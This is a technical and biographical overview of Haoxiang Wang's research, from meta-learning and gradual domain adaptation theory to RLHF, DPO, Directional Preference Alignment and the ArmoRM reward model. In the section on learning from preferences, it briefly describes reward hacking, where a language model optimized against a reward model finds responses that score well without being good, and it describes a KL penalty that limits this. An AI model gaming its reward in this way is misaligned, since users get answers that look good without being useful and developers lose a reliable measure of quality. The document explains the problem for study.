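# Haoxiang Wang's research career, from learning theory to reward modeling

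## Education, positions and the ideas his work builds on

Haoxiang Wang is a machine learning researcher at Luma AI, which builds models that generate images and video. He specializes in post-training, the training a model gets after its initial training on large amounts of general data. He received his doctorate from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC) in 2024. His best-known work is ArmoRM, a model from the same year that scores chatbot answers on several qualities. Before that he worked mostly on theory, studying how a model can apply what it learned on one task to another and why its accuracy falls when the data change.

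### Positions, 2015 to 2026

Wang earned his bachelor's degree at UIUC in 2019 with two majors, one in physics and the other in statistics and computer science. He stayed there for a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering. According to his CV, he started the bachelor's degree in 2015 and the doctorate in 2019. Han Zhao and Bo Li advised his doctoral work and chaired his dissertation committee.

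Wang spent three summers of his doctorate in industry, at Waymo (the former Google self-driving car project) in 2021, Amazon Braket (the quantum computing team of Amazon Web Services) in 2022, and Apple in 2023. The last two jobs led to papers. At Amazon he adapted transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict properties of quantum systems. At Apple he and his colleagues merged two vision models, SAM and CLIP, into one. His bibliography lists no paper from Waymo, but according to his CV he worked there on using mixtures of experts to make perception systems more robust. In these networks, a small gating component sets how much each of several specialized parts contributes. He returned to that design in 2024, when he and his co-authors gave ArmoRM a gating network.

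In April 2024 Wang wrote that he would join NVIDIA Research as a research scientist in June. His dissertation is dated December 6, 2024, so if he kept to that plan, he had been in the job for about six months when he finished his degree. Two papers on reward models that he co-wrote with Zhao date from this overlap, the ArmoRM paper from June and another from September. At NVIDIA he contributed to Cosmos, a family of open models for robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

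By spring 2026 Wang had moved to Luma AI, the latest employer he names. He names himself as a core contributor to Uni-1, which the company released in March 2026 and describes in *UNI-1* as its first model that both interprets and generates images. He gives no date for the move. *DuoGen*, a paper he wrote with members of the Cosmos team, came out in February 2026, but papers often appear after an author has left, so it does not establish when he moved.

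### Advisers, co-authors and namesakes

Zhao is Wang's most frequent co-author. The main computer science bibliography, dblp, lists sixteen distinct papers from 2020 to 2024 in its entry *Haoxiang Wang 0003*. Zhao co-wrote eleven of them, including all five that first appeared in 2024. Their first joint paper dates from June 2021, before they were colleagues. Zhao started at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign that August, according to the university's *Han Zhao*. He works on trustworthy machine learning, especially transfer learning, the study of how a model can apply what it learned on one problem to another. Wang's doctoral papers are in that area.

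Bo Li, an early collaborator, co-wrote Wang's 2020 paper on the theory of meta-learning (training a model to pick up new tasks quickly) and six more of his papers through 2023. She co-wrote none of his 2024 papers, when he was writing mostly about language models. Li studies robustness, privacy and generalization, often in the context of attacks on machine learning systems. Her current affiliation is unclear. Schmidt Sciences (*Bo Li*) lists her at UIUC, but her own page lists the University of Chicago.

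Tong Zhang, a professor of computer science at UIUC, co-authored four papers with Wang but was not his adviser and did not sit on his dissertation committee. Zhang has worked at IBM, Yahoo, Baidu, Tencent and several universities, and his research interests range from learning theory to the post-training of language models. All four papers are on alignment, the effort to make models behave as people want, and Wei Xiong is also a co-author of each. Xiong, a doctoral student of Zhang and Nan Jiang at UIUC, works on the mathematics and algorithms of learning from human preferences. He also started RLHFlow, the open-source project through which the group released its code and models.

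Co-authors also help identify Wang's papers, because his name is common. The editors of dblp distinguish seven researchers called Haoxiang Wang, the others at institutions such as Cornell and Tsinghua. They have filed his papers up to 2024 under the UIUC entry, but his NVIDIA papers are under dblp's *Haoxiang Wang*, an entry for unassigned work. That entry also holds articles on removing clouds from satellite images and on screening compounds against HIV, which are easy to set aside. A 2025 paper on generating images without leaking private data and an ICML 2025 paper on estimating treatment effects are harder to judge, since both are close to his field. Neither has a co-author from his other work, and Wang lists neither among his selected publications, so nothing ties them to him. dblp also leaves a NeurIPS 2019 paper on optimization, *Learning Positive Functions with Pseudo Mirror Descent*,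 unassigned, but his CV lists it with the same three co-authors.

### Features, heads and changing data

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes in the last hidden layer are the input's features, and the final layer, which turns them into an output, is the head. In the simplest case, the head is a list of weights, and the output is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. If a network computes the features 3 and 1 for a chatbot's answer, and both weights are 0.5, the output is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. An answer with features 1 and 1 would get an output of 1. Real networks do the same arithmetic with thousands of features.

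This division is useful because one can change the head and keep the rest. Nearly all the data and computing needed to train a large network go into the layers that compute the features, whereas fitting a new head takes little of either. A language model's usual head produces one number for every word or word fragment that could come next. Replacing it with a head that has a single output lets the model grade text instead of writing it. A head with several outputs can give separate grades for, say, helpfulness and safety.

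Features can mislead when the data change. Most machine learning theory assumes that a model's training examples and the examples it sees later come from the same probability distribution. A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the later one. For example, a network might learn to detect pneumonia from the X-rays of one hospital, where the machine used for the sickest patients leaves a small mark on the film. The mark predicts pneumonia very well there, so the head gives it a large weight. At another hospital, the mark is unrelated to pneumonia and the network fails, even though the disease looks the same. Researchers call a link like the one between the mark and pneumonia a spurious correlation.

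In his dissertation, *Reliable and efficient machine learning under distribution shifts*, Wang (2024) separates data distribution shifts, of which the X-rays would be an example, from task distribution shifts, where the task itself changes and the model has to adapt. He places Directional Preference Alignment, a method from early 2024 for fitting a language model to users who want different things, in the second category. One user's preference for short answers and another's for thorough ones are, in effect, two tasks for a single model. This is the most direct link Wang himself draws between his theoretical work and his work on language models. It is limited evidence of a connection, because the dissertation's abstract has to fit several years of papers into one story and leaves out ArmoRM altogether.

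Self-training is a way to use new, unlabeled data. A model first learns from labeled examples, then assigns its own labels, known as pseudo-labels, to unlabeled ones and trains again on the result, often for several rounds. The danger is that the model trains on incorrect pseudo-labels as if they were correct. A common safeguard is to keep only high-confidence pseudo-labels. Self-training works best when the new data are close to the old, because most of the pseudo-labels will then be right. Wang's doctoral papers on gradually drifting data rely on this point. He, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, applied the same procedure to human preferences.

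### Learning from preferences

Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on such comparisons. People first compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers then use these choices to train a reward model, which scores responses in place of human judges. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score well. The reward model is necessary because this last stage can involve far more responses than people could read.

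A comparison says which response won and gives no score, so the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

The two answers above have scores of 2 and 1, so the exponent is −1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, the result is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, and the model predicts that people will choose the first answer 73% of the time. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, and equal scores always give 50%. A score of 2 therefore doesn't show by itself whether an answer is good or merely better than a bad one.

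Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimizing the negative logarithm of the predicted probability. The penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the person chose the first answer, but rises to −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, with a larger correction, if they chose the second. Self-training can use the same probability to measure confidence. A 90% cutoff would exclude a pair scored 2 and 1, since only pairs whose scores differ by at least 2.2 pass.

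The formula assumes one scale of quality for everybody, a weakness that bears on much of Wang's later work. Suppose that half of all users prefer the shorter of two answers nine times in ten and the other half prefer the longer one just as firmly. A single Bradley-Terry model that can't distinguish between users can at best give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, which is wrong for both groups. In *MiCRo*, a 2025 paper without Wang, Zhao, Zhang and their students proved that when preferences come from a mixture of groups, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that it cannot eliminate. One response is a multi-objective reward model, which gives separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity. *MiCRo* also criticizes that approach, because detailed ratings are expensive and whoever collects them has to fix the list of qualities in advance.

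Training a language model only to maximize a reward model's score tends to go wrong. The reward model is only an approximation, so with enough optimization the language model finds responses that score well without being good. This is called reward hacking. To limit it, the standard formulation, which Xiong and his co-authors studied mathematically, maximizes the average score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The developer chooses β.

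To see what β does, suppose a model starts out giving the two answers, with their scores of 2 and 1, equally often. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The trained model gives the first answer 73% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 0.5, and almost always with β = 0.1. A small β is fine if the scores are reliable enough. But if the first answer scored higher only because it was longer, a model trained with a small β will still give it nearly every time.

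Rejection sampling fine-tuning is a simpler way to get high reward scores. The language model writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the language model then trains to imitate the best one. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) built on this method, which Meta had used for its Llama 2 models. The method is stable and easy to program because the last step is ordinary imitation. But it makes no use of the rejected responses, and it can only select from responses the model already writes at least occasionally.

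Direct preference optimization (DPO) does learn from the losing responses, and it needs no separate reward model in the training step. It starts from the solution just described. If the best model is the starting model with each probability multiplied by e^(score/β), then one can run the equation backwards and recover the score from the two models:

score = β × ln(new probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

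The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. The resulting formula for the probability of a human choice contains only the language model and its starting version, so a developer can train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With β = 0.1, a difference of one point requires the odds between the two answers to change by a factor of about 22,000. This change applies to the probability of whole answers, so it is spread over hundreds of words.

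In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of response pairs, which another model may have written. As training goes on, the language model's responses look less like those in the set, which is also a distribution shift. Xiong and his co-authors argued for repeating the procedure in rounds, with the current model writing new responses, which are then compared and used as new training pairs.

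## Doctoral research on related tasks and changing data, 2019 to 2024

Before he turned to language models, Wang mostly studied what happens when a trained network is applied to a new task, or to new data for an old one. His two main results from this period appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. In 2021 he, Zhao and Li showed that one way of training on many tasks comes close to another that needs much more computation. A year later they proved that self-training on gradually changing data accumulates error far more slowly than earlier theory allowed.

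### Multi-task learning and meta-learning

Multi-task learning trains one network on several related tasks at once. The tasks share the layers that compute the features, and each task has its own output head. Meta-learning also trains on many tasks, but it aims to prepare the network to learn a new task from only a few labeled examples. A common test is 5-way 5-shot image classification, in which the network gets five labeled photos of each of five new kinds of object and must then sort other photos into those five classes.

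Many meta-learning methods descend from MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which has two nested loops. The inner loop adapts the network to one task, usually in a few small steps. The outer loop changes the network so that this adaptation works better across all the training tasks. The outer loop takes a lot of computation because it has to calculate how changing the network would alter the inner loop's result. MAML adapts every layer in the inner loop, while simpler descendants such as ANIL and MetaOptNet adapt only the final layer, called the head.

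Wang, Zhao and Li (2021), in *Bridging Multi-Task Learning and Meta-Learning*, compared these head-only methods with multi-task learning. Let φ(Xᵢ) be the features of the examples in task i, wᵢ the head for that task and Yᵢ the correct labels. Multi-task learning looks for the features and heads that together minimize

sum over all tasks of loss(φ(Xᵢ)wᵢ, Yᵢ).

Meta-learning minimizes the same sum over the features alone. Whenever the features change, the inner loop refits each task's head by minimizing the task's loss plus a regularizer, a penalty that keeps the head from fitting a few examples too closely. Without the regularizer, the two problems have the same minimum, because searching over features and heads together gives the same lowest value as finding the best heads for every possible set of features and then picking the best set.

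That doesn't settle whether the two methods produce similar networks, since a large network can fit its training data in many ways and each may give different answers on a new task. The authors therefore also compared predictions, using ANIL as the meta-learning method. Both networks receive a fresh head, which trains on the new task's few labeled examples while the features stay fixed. For very wide networks, the average gap between their predictions is at most

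O(λτ + 1/L) + ε.

λ is the learning rate (step size) of ANIL's inner loop and τ is the number of steps, so λτ indicates roughly how far the loop moves the head. L is the number of layers. The last term, ε, halves when the network becomes about four times as wide. The O means "up to a constant factor", which here depends on factors such as the number of tasks and examples. According to Wang and colleagues, λτ is between 0.01 and 0.5 in practice, and the leading models have at least 12 layers, so 1/L is at most about 0.08. Both numbers are small, but they can't be converted into percentage points without knowing the constant.

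The proof relies on the fact that the weights of very wide networks hardly move during training. The output is therefore almost linear in the weights, and one can write the trained network's predictions as a kernel regression, a combination of the training labels weighted by how similar each training example is to the new one. Multi-task learning and ANIL correspond to different measures of similarity, or kernels. Wang and his coauthors showed that this difference matters less as the network gets deeper.

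The two halves of the theory describe different situations. The objectives match exactly if the inner loop finds the best possible head, but the bound on the predictions is tightest if the inner loop barely changes the head. If the inner loop trains the head for a long time, λτ is large and the bound is weak.

In a test on artificial regression tasks, the gap shrank with more layers and with a smaller λτ, as the bound implies. The larger experiments used photos and a 12-layer convolutional network. These experiments had to depart from the theory because the researchers couldn't store one head per task. On the benchmark tiered-ImageNet, the 351 training classes can form about 43 billion different five-class tasks. The researchers kept a single head with 351 outputs and used the relevant five for each task, so tasks with a class in common also shared part of their heads.

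They compared the result with MetaOptNet, a state-of-the-art method at the time. The table gives accuracy in percent on new five-class tasks.

| Benchmark | Labeled examples per class | Multi-task learning | MetaOptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet | 1 | 59.84 | 62.64 |
| mini-ImageNet | 5 | 77.72 | 78.63 |
| tiered-ImageNet | 1 | 67.11 | 65.99 |
| tiered-ImageNet | 5 | 83.69 | 81.56 |
| CIFAR-FS | 1 | 69.5 | 72.6 |
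| CIFAR-FS | 5 | 84.1 | 84.3 |
| FC100 | 1 | 42.4 | 41.1 |
| FC100 | 5 | 57.7 | 55.5 |

Multi-task learning was more accurate than MetaOptNet on tiered-ImageNet and FC100. On mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS, it scored about three points lower with one labeled example per class, and less than a point lower with five. The larger difference was in training time. On mini-ImageNet with five examples per class, multi-task learning took 3.7 GPU hours, while MetaOptNet took 85.6, about 23 times as long. On tiered-ImageNet, multi-task learning was 3.6 times faster at its best accuracy, and 11 times faster with a shorter training run that only matched MetaOptNet's accuracy.

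These results make a good practical case for multi-task learning, but they don't test the theorem. The proof covers fully connected networks and some variants with residual connections (shortcuts that skip layers). Wang and his coauthors note that it doesn't directly apply to the convolutional networks in the photo experiments. The proof also concerns ANIL, not MetaOptNet. And similar accuracy doesn't show that two methods make similar predictions, because they can make different mistakes.

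Wang's next paper on the subject noted that MAML is related to multi-task learning but focused on MAML itself. In *Global Convergence of MAML and Theory-Inspired Neural Architecture Search for Few-Shot Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved that MAML reduces the training error of a sufficiently wide network to zero. They then used the corresponding kernel to rank network designs without training them. On mini-ImageNet, the search took 1.54 GPU hours, compared with 168 for an earlier method, and found designs with similar accuracy. They trained the chosen networks in the ordinary way instead of with MAML and fitted a new head for each test task, because this was faster and needed less memory.

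### Gradual domain adaptation

In the second line of work, the task stays the same and the data change. One example is a collection of American high school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, which researchers use to test gender classifiers. Suppose only the oldest photos have labels. A classifier trained on them may do badly on photos from the 2010s, but the photos from each period look much like those from just before. Gradual domain adaptation uses the unlabeled photos in between. Each data distribution along the way is called a domain. The labeled one is the source, the final one is the target, and the others are intermediate domains.

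In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) proposed gradual self-training, a simple method for this setting that goes through the domains in order. At each of T steps, the current classifier assigns pseudo-labels to the next domain's data, and a new classifier trains on them. The method uses no true labels after the source domain, so errors can accumulate, and the theoretical problem is to determine how fast they do.

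The 2020 analysis multiplies the error at each step. In the notation of Wang's paper, the error after a step is at most

2 / (1 − RΔ∞) × the error before it, plus other terms.

R limits how sharply the classifier's output can change when the input changes a little. Δ∞ is the size of the shift, measured by the farthest that any part of the data has to move. The analysis requires RΔ∞ to be less than 1, so the factor is never below 2. If the bound at least doubles at each step, a source error of 1% leads to a bound of at least 1,024% after ten steps, which is uninformative because no classifier can be wrong more than 100% of the time. The bound also gets worse with every additional domain, although experiments had found that a fair number of intermediate domains helps.

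In *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Li and Zhao (2022) replaced the multiplication with addition. They first compared a fixed classifier's error on two neighboring domains. The Wasserstein distance between the domains is, in its simplest version, the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one domain into the other. If that distance is small and the classifier's output changes smoothly, its average error on the two domains must be similar. A new classifier is then trained to reproduce the old one's labels and, given enough examples, does about as well on the new domain as the old one would. Each step therefore adds one amount of error for the shift and another for the limited number of examples, without multiplying the existing error. If every step added half a percentage point, ten steps would raise an error of 1% to 6%.

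Their full bound on the target error is

ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT)).

The source error is ε₀, Δ is the average distance between neighboring domains, and n is the number of examples in each. TΔ is the length of the whole path from source to target. T/√n is the sampling error that builds up over T rounds of pseudo-labels. The last term falls as T grows, because every extra domain supplies another n examples. Wang and his coauthors derived it using tools from online learning, the theory of models that update as data arrive. Adding up the errors from each step would have given a bound that always rises with T. Their result also applies to many more loss functions than the 2020 analysis, which covered only one rarely used loss, and to distances that are less sensitive to a few outliers.

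The improvement is in how the bound grows, and the bound is still far from a usable estimate of the error. The Õ notation hides logarithms as well as constants. For a three-layer network, the size used in the paper's experiments, one hidden term is √((log nT)⁷/(nT)). With a constant of 1, that term alone exceeds 100% until the domains contain about two billion examples in total.

Because some terms rise with T and others fall, there is a best number of steps. Let D be the distance from source to target, and Δmax the largest average step allowed. The best T is then the larger of

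D/Δmax and Õ((1/(1 + Δmax√n))^(2/3)).

D/Δmax is the smallest number of steps that can cover the distance. If D is 1 and Δmax is 0.1, for example, that number is ten. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the other quantity never exceeds 1, so D/Δmax will usually be the deciding one. The path also matters, because TΔ can't be smaller than D and equals D only when the intermediate domains lie on the Wasserstein geodesic, the shortest path between source and target. When the intermediate domains can be chosen, it therefore helps to keep them close to that path.

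Wang and colleagues tested gradual self-training on four datasets: the yearbook portraits, handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, digits with shifted pixel values, and forest records sorted by distance from water. They varied T and n and repeated each experiment 20 times. As T increased, error on the target first fell, then rose, as the new bound implies. The 2020 bound, which only rises, can't account for the initial fall. But this is fairly weak support for the exact formula, since any theory with one rising and one falling term would predict the same shape.

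*Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the work, tested the advice about the path more directly. It appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2024 and added an algorithm called GOAT, which builds intermediate data when few or none are available. GOAT first uses the early layers of the network to convert the source and target examples into features. It then pairs source points with target points so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, a calculation known as optimal transport. Finally, it places new points on the straight line between partners. With three intermediate domains, these points lie 25%, 50% and 75% of the way from source to target. Gradual self-training then runs through the domains in order.

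GOAT mixes features because mixing pixels works badly. For example, an even blend of an upright digit and a rotated one shows both digits faintly rather than one digit turned halfway. The method also assumes that the relation between features and labels is the same in every domain. Without this assumption, unlabeled data would not be enough to judge the distance between domains.

The table compares the accuracy of plain gradual self-training and GOAT on the target, in percent. "Real domains" are intermediate domains that come with the dataset. The GOAT figures are the best among runs that generated one to four domains in each gap, so the comparison slightly favors GOAT.

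| Dataset | No real domains: plain | No real domains: GOAT | Four real domains: plain | Four real domains: GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits (45 degrees) | 50.3 | 48.5 | 75.5 | 86.4 |
| Color-shifted digits | 40.5 | 79.1 | 77.4 | 91.8 |
| Portraits | 73.3 | 74.2 | 82.0 | 83.6 |
| Forest cover | 63.0 | 66.5 | 67.7 | 69.7 |

GOAT's gains are very large for the color shift, where a straight line between two images is close to the real change. On the portraits, the gains are about the size of the margin of error or smaller. GOAT didn't help on rotated digits without a real intermediate domain. He and colleagues suggest that a straight line then approximates a rotation poorly, even among features, and that real intermediate domains keep the generated ones closer to the true path.

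They also tested whether it matters how source and target examples are paired for mixing. On rotated digits with two real domains, random or uniform pairings brought almost no improvement over plain self-training. Pairings chosen by optimal transport did nearly as well as pairing each digit with its own rotated copy. This is the best evidence in either paper for the advice to follow the shortest path, though it comes from one artificial dataset in which every example has an exact counterpart.

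### Other papers from the doctoral years

Gradual adaptation requires unlabeled data from the target. In *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022), Wang, Si and colleagues addressed the harder case where only labeled data from several training environments are available. Their method looks for feature directions along which a class stays the same across environments, and fits a new classifier to those directions alone. One version needs more environments than there are spurious dimensions, while another needs only two if the spread of the spurious features differs between them. In a test on photos of waterbirds and landbirds with misleading backgrounds, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 62.9% to 82.5%. The gain was only 0.2 points for a network already trained to improve accuracy on that group. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues extended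 the method to more than two classes and to regression in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023). In *Enhancing Compositional Generalization via Compositional Feature Alignment* (2024), Wang, Si and Zhao proved that a suitable training objective splits features into a part for the class and a part for the domain, even if some combinations of class and domain are missing from the training data.

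Wang also co-wrote several papers on other topics. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Positive Functions with Pseudo Mirror Descent*, developed a faster way to estimate functions that can't be negative, such as the rate at which events occur. Wang's quantum paper from Amazon, *Predicting Properties of Quantum Systems with Conditional Generative Models*, appeared in 2022. dblp lists him as a co-author of another 2022 paper, on recommendation systems whose data change over time.

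His Apple paper *SAM-CLIP* (2023) combines two image models: SAM, which is good at locating objects, and CLIP, which is good at recognizing them. He and his colleagues trained one network to imitate both, and kept training it on old material so that it would lose little of either ability. The merged model set a new record for labeling the regions of an image without being trained for that task.

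## The move to alignment and reward models, 2023 to 2024

Like the vision models that Wang merged at Apple, language models can lose old abilities when they learn new ones. Training on human preferences can make them lose some knowledge and skill, which researchers call the alignment tax. Wang co-wrote a 2023 paper on such forgetting, *Speciality vs Generality*, with Yong Lin as first author. In early 2024, he and Lin cited it as evidence that replaying old examples reduces the tax, and they used replay in their own alignment method.

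Their method was the subject of a 2024 paper, the first of four on learning from preferences that Wang co-wrote that year. The third introduced ArmoRM. All four depend on how well a model can judge text.

### Directional Preference Alignment

Many users want answers that are helpful and short, but training a model to be helpful tends to make its answers longer. One cause is verbosity bias, the tendency of human and machine judges to score longer answers higher regardless of quality. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposed Directional Preference Alignment, which lets each user set the trade-off between helpfulness and length numerically.

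The method starts with a multi-objective reward model that rates helpfulness and verbosity from 0 to 100. A user's preference is a pair of numbers, v = (v₁, v₂), whose squares add up to one. Geometrically, it is an arrow of length one that points toward what the user wants. An answer's score for that user is

v₁ × helpfulness + v₂ × verbosity.

A user who dislikes long answers might have v = (0.8, −0.6), where the first number weights helpfulness and the second weights verbosity. For this user, an answer with helpfulness 80 and verbosity 70 scores 64 − 42 = 22, and a shorter one with helpfulness 70 and verbosity 40 scores 56 − 24 = 32. For a user with v = (1, 0), who cares only about helpfulness, the longer answer scores higher, 80 to 70.

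The group trained the language model with a variant of rejection sampling fine-tuning. In a typical round, they drew five preference vectors for each prompt and had the model write 16 responses for each vector. They then trained the model on the best response for each vector, with the vector written into its instructions. To limit the alignment tax, they included original responses from the dataset, which made up about 15% of the training data. After four rounds, a single model could serve users with different preferences.

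An earlier method, SteerLM, had users request exact scores, such as helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1. Wang and colleagues point out that such a request may be impossible to meet, since nobody can write a very helpful summary of *Romeo and Juliet* in a few words. Specifying a direction instead avoids this problem because the user asks only for the best available compromise.

They tested the method on Mistral-7B, an open language model, and compared it with SteerLM and with a version of Mistral-7B trained by DPO. On 2,000 prompts scored by their own reward model, the new model's answers had the best trade-off between helpfulness and brevity. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to 805 prompts with reference answers, the new model did better than SteerLM but was only competitive with the DPO version. The group attributes this weaker result to differences between the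 preferences of their reward model and those of GPT-4 Turbo. AlpacaEval is the fairer test, because the reward model had also selected the training responses. But GPT-4 judges tend to favor long answers, which disadvantages a model that can be told to write short ones.

### RLHF Workflow

Anthropic and Meta had both reported that RLHF works better when developers keep collecting preferences on the model's latest responses, but neither had fully released its data and training details. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gave an open recipe for doing this with DPO. The group, from Salesforce and UIUC, couldn't afford to have people judge new responses in every round, so it trained a reward model to judge them instead.

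The recipe starts with a version of Llama-3 8B trained to follow instructions. In each of three rounds, the language model generates several responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the reward model ranks them. The best and worst responses to each prompt form a new training pair, and DPO trains the language model on all the pairs so far. The table compares the result with other versions of Llama-3 8B. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores are win rates in percent, with AlpacaEval 2 adjusted for answer length. MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

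| Version of Llama-3 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| One round of DPO on existing data | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| Three rounds with new responses | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 |
| Meta's own chat version | 22.9 | 8.16 | 20.6 |

The new model outscored Meta's on all three benchmarks. The comparison with ordinary DPO doesn't isolate the effect of the repeated rounds, because the one-round model was trained on a different dataset, Nectar. Some of the difference may come from the data or the judge.

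The alignment tax was small. Accuracy on grade-school math rose from 74.2% to 80.7%, while scores on two programming tests fell by 0.6 and 1.5 points. Verbosity was a bigger problem. The reward model's scores correlated only weakly with length (0.06 on average), yet the trained model wrote much longer answers than before. When the group subtracted a small penalty from the reward for each character, the average length fell from 656 to 382. The score on AlpacaEval 2 rose to 38.1, but the score on Arena-Hard, which did not adjust for length, dropped to 22.1.

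Dong and colleagues also warn against reading too much into such scores. One version of their model scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval 2 but did much worse on academic tests, so they chose another after people had looked at its answers to a random set of prompts.

According to the paper's contribution statement, Wang worked mainly on the models that judge responses. He started the training code for a pairwise preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts the better one, and ran experiments on this model and the Bradley-Terry reward model. He also collected and filtered the prompts, helped clean the preference data, and wrote much of the section on reward modeling. Xiong initiated the project, and Bo Pang of Salesforce ran most of the final language model training. The Bradley-Terry reward model became the starting point for ArmoRM.

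### ArmoRM

An ordinary reward model gives a response a single score without explaining it. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) introduced ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), which gives a response 19 scores and then combines them with weights that depend on the prompt.

"Absolute rating" refers to the training data. In several preference datasets, judges rated each response separately, and the developers then turned the ratings into pairs. This discards information, because a pair rated 5 and 1 gets the same label as a pair rated 3 and 2. ArmoRM learns from the original ratings in eight datasets. Five of its scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, come from HelpSteer, where 200 people in the United States rated the responses. Another five, including honesty and truthfulness,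 come from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated them. Five more concern code, one concerns safety, and three are overall grades.

The group replaced the head of its Bradley-Terry reward model with a new linear head with 19 outputs, one for each quality being rated, and froze the rest of the model. Only the new head needed training, so linear regression on a CPU was enough. The group converted all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. No response had ratings for all 19 qualities, so the group computed errors only on the available ratings. It kept similar qualities separate, such as the two kinds of helpfulness, because different judges had used different criteria.

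Most of the 19 scores turned out to rise with verbosity, so any weighted average of them would have favored long answers. The correction is

adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity score.

Each quality has its own λ, chosen so that the adjusted score has no rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. If λ is 0.5 for helpfulness, an answer with helpfulness 0.8 and verbosity 0.7 gets an adjusted score of 0.45, while one with helpfulness 0.7 and verbosity 0.4 gets 0.50 and ranks higher. The correction holds only on average and for data like UltraFeedback, and it also penalizes answers that need to be long. The final score can still have a verbosity bias, because a weighted sum can have a rank correlation with verbosity even when each of its parts has none.

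A small gating network then takes the features of the prompt as input and outputs 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to one. The final score is the sum of each adjusted score multiplied by its weight. Safety should count heavily for a prompt that could lead to a dangerous answer, and hardly at all for a math problem.

Nobody had labeled the right weights, so the gating network learned them from roughly a million preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry formula. The final scores lie close together, so the formula first multiplies them by a scaling factor that starts at 100 and changes during training. At 100, a score difference of 0.01 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred.

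The gating network sets the weights from the prompt alone, so two answers to the same prompt always get the same weights. One can therefore split the difference between their final scores into 19 parts and see which qualities decided the result.

### ArmoRM's results on RewardBench

RewardBench is a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model is correct on a prompt if it scores the better response higher. The table shows accuracy in percent. The overall score also includes some older test sets at half weight.

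| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B reward model | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| Pairwise preference model (8B) | 85.7 | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.2 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Bradley-Terry model ArmoRM started from (8B) | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |

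ArmoRM came within 0.3 points of a reward model more than 40 times its size. It also beat GPT-4 Turbo by 4.8 points, and Wang and colleagues suggest using it as a cheaper replacement for GPT-4 in many labeling jobs. It scored 5.4 points higher than the model it started from, with nearly all of the gain coming from Chat Hard and Reasoning.

The paper doesn't establish what caused this gain. It has no ablation, a test in which researchers remove one component at a time, so readers can't separate the effects of the 19 scores, the verbosity correction and the gating network. The gating network also learned from data the starting model had not used: 80,000 pairs from PRM-Phase-2, a collection of math solutions, and 200,000 pairs from another dataset. The extra math data could explain part of the improvement in reasoning. The way the starting model reads responses could also explain part of it,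 since the pairwise model from *RLHF Workflow* scored 94.7 on reasoning without separate scores for different qualities.

Wang and his co-authors also didn't test whether seeing the 19 scores and their weights helps people understand ArmoRM's decisions. They didn't train a language model on ArmoRM's scores, which would have shown whether the verbosity correction still works when a model is optimized for those scores.

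### Later use and tests of ArmoRM

ArmoRM ranked first on RewardBench when it was released, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), which tests it and four other reward models for social bias. By September 2025 it had fallen to 24th, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a single-score model of the same size, was 11th. Other researchers have used ArmoRM as a ready-made judge. In *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025), for instance, it scores candidate rewrites of a text during a search for the best one.

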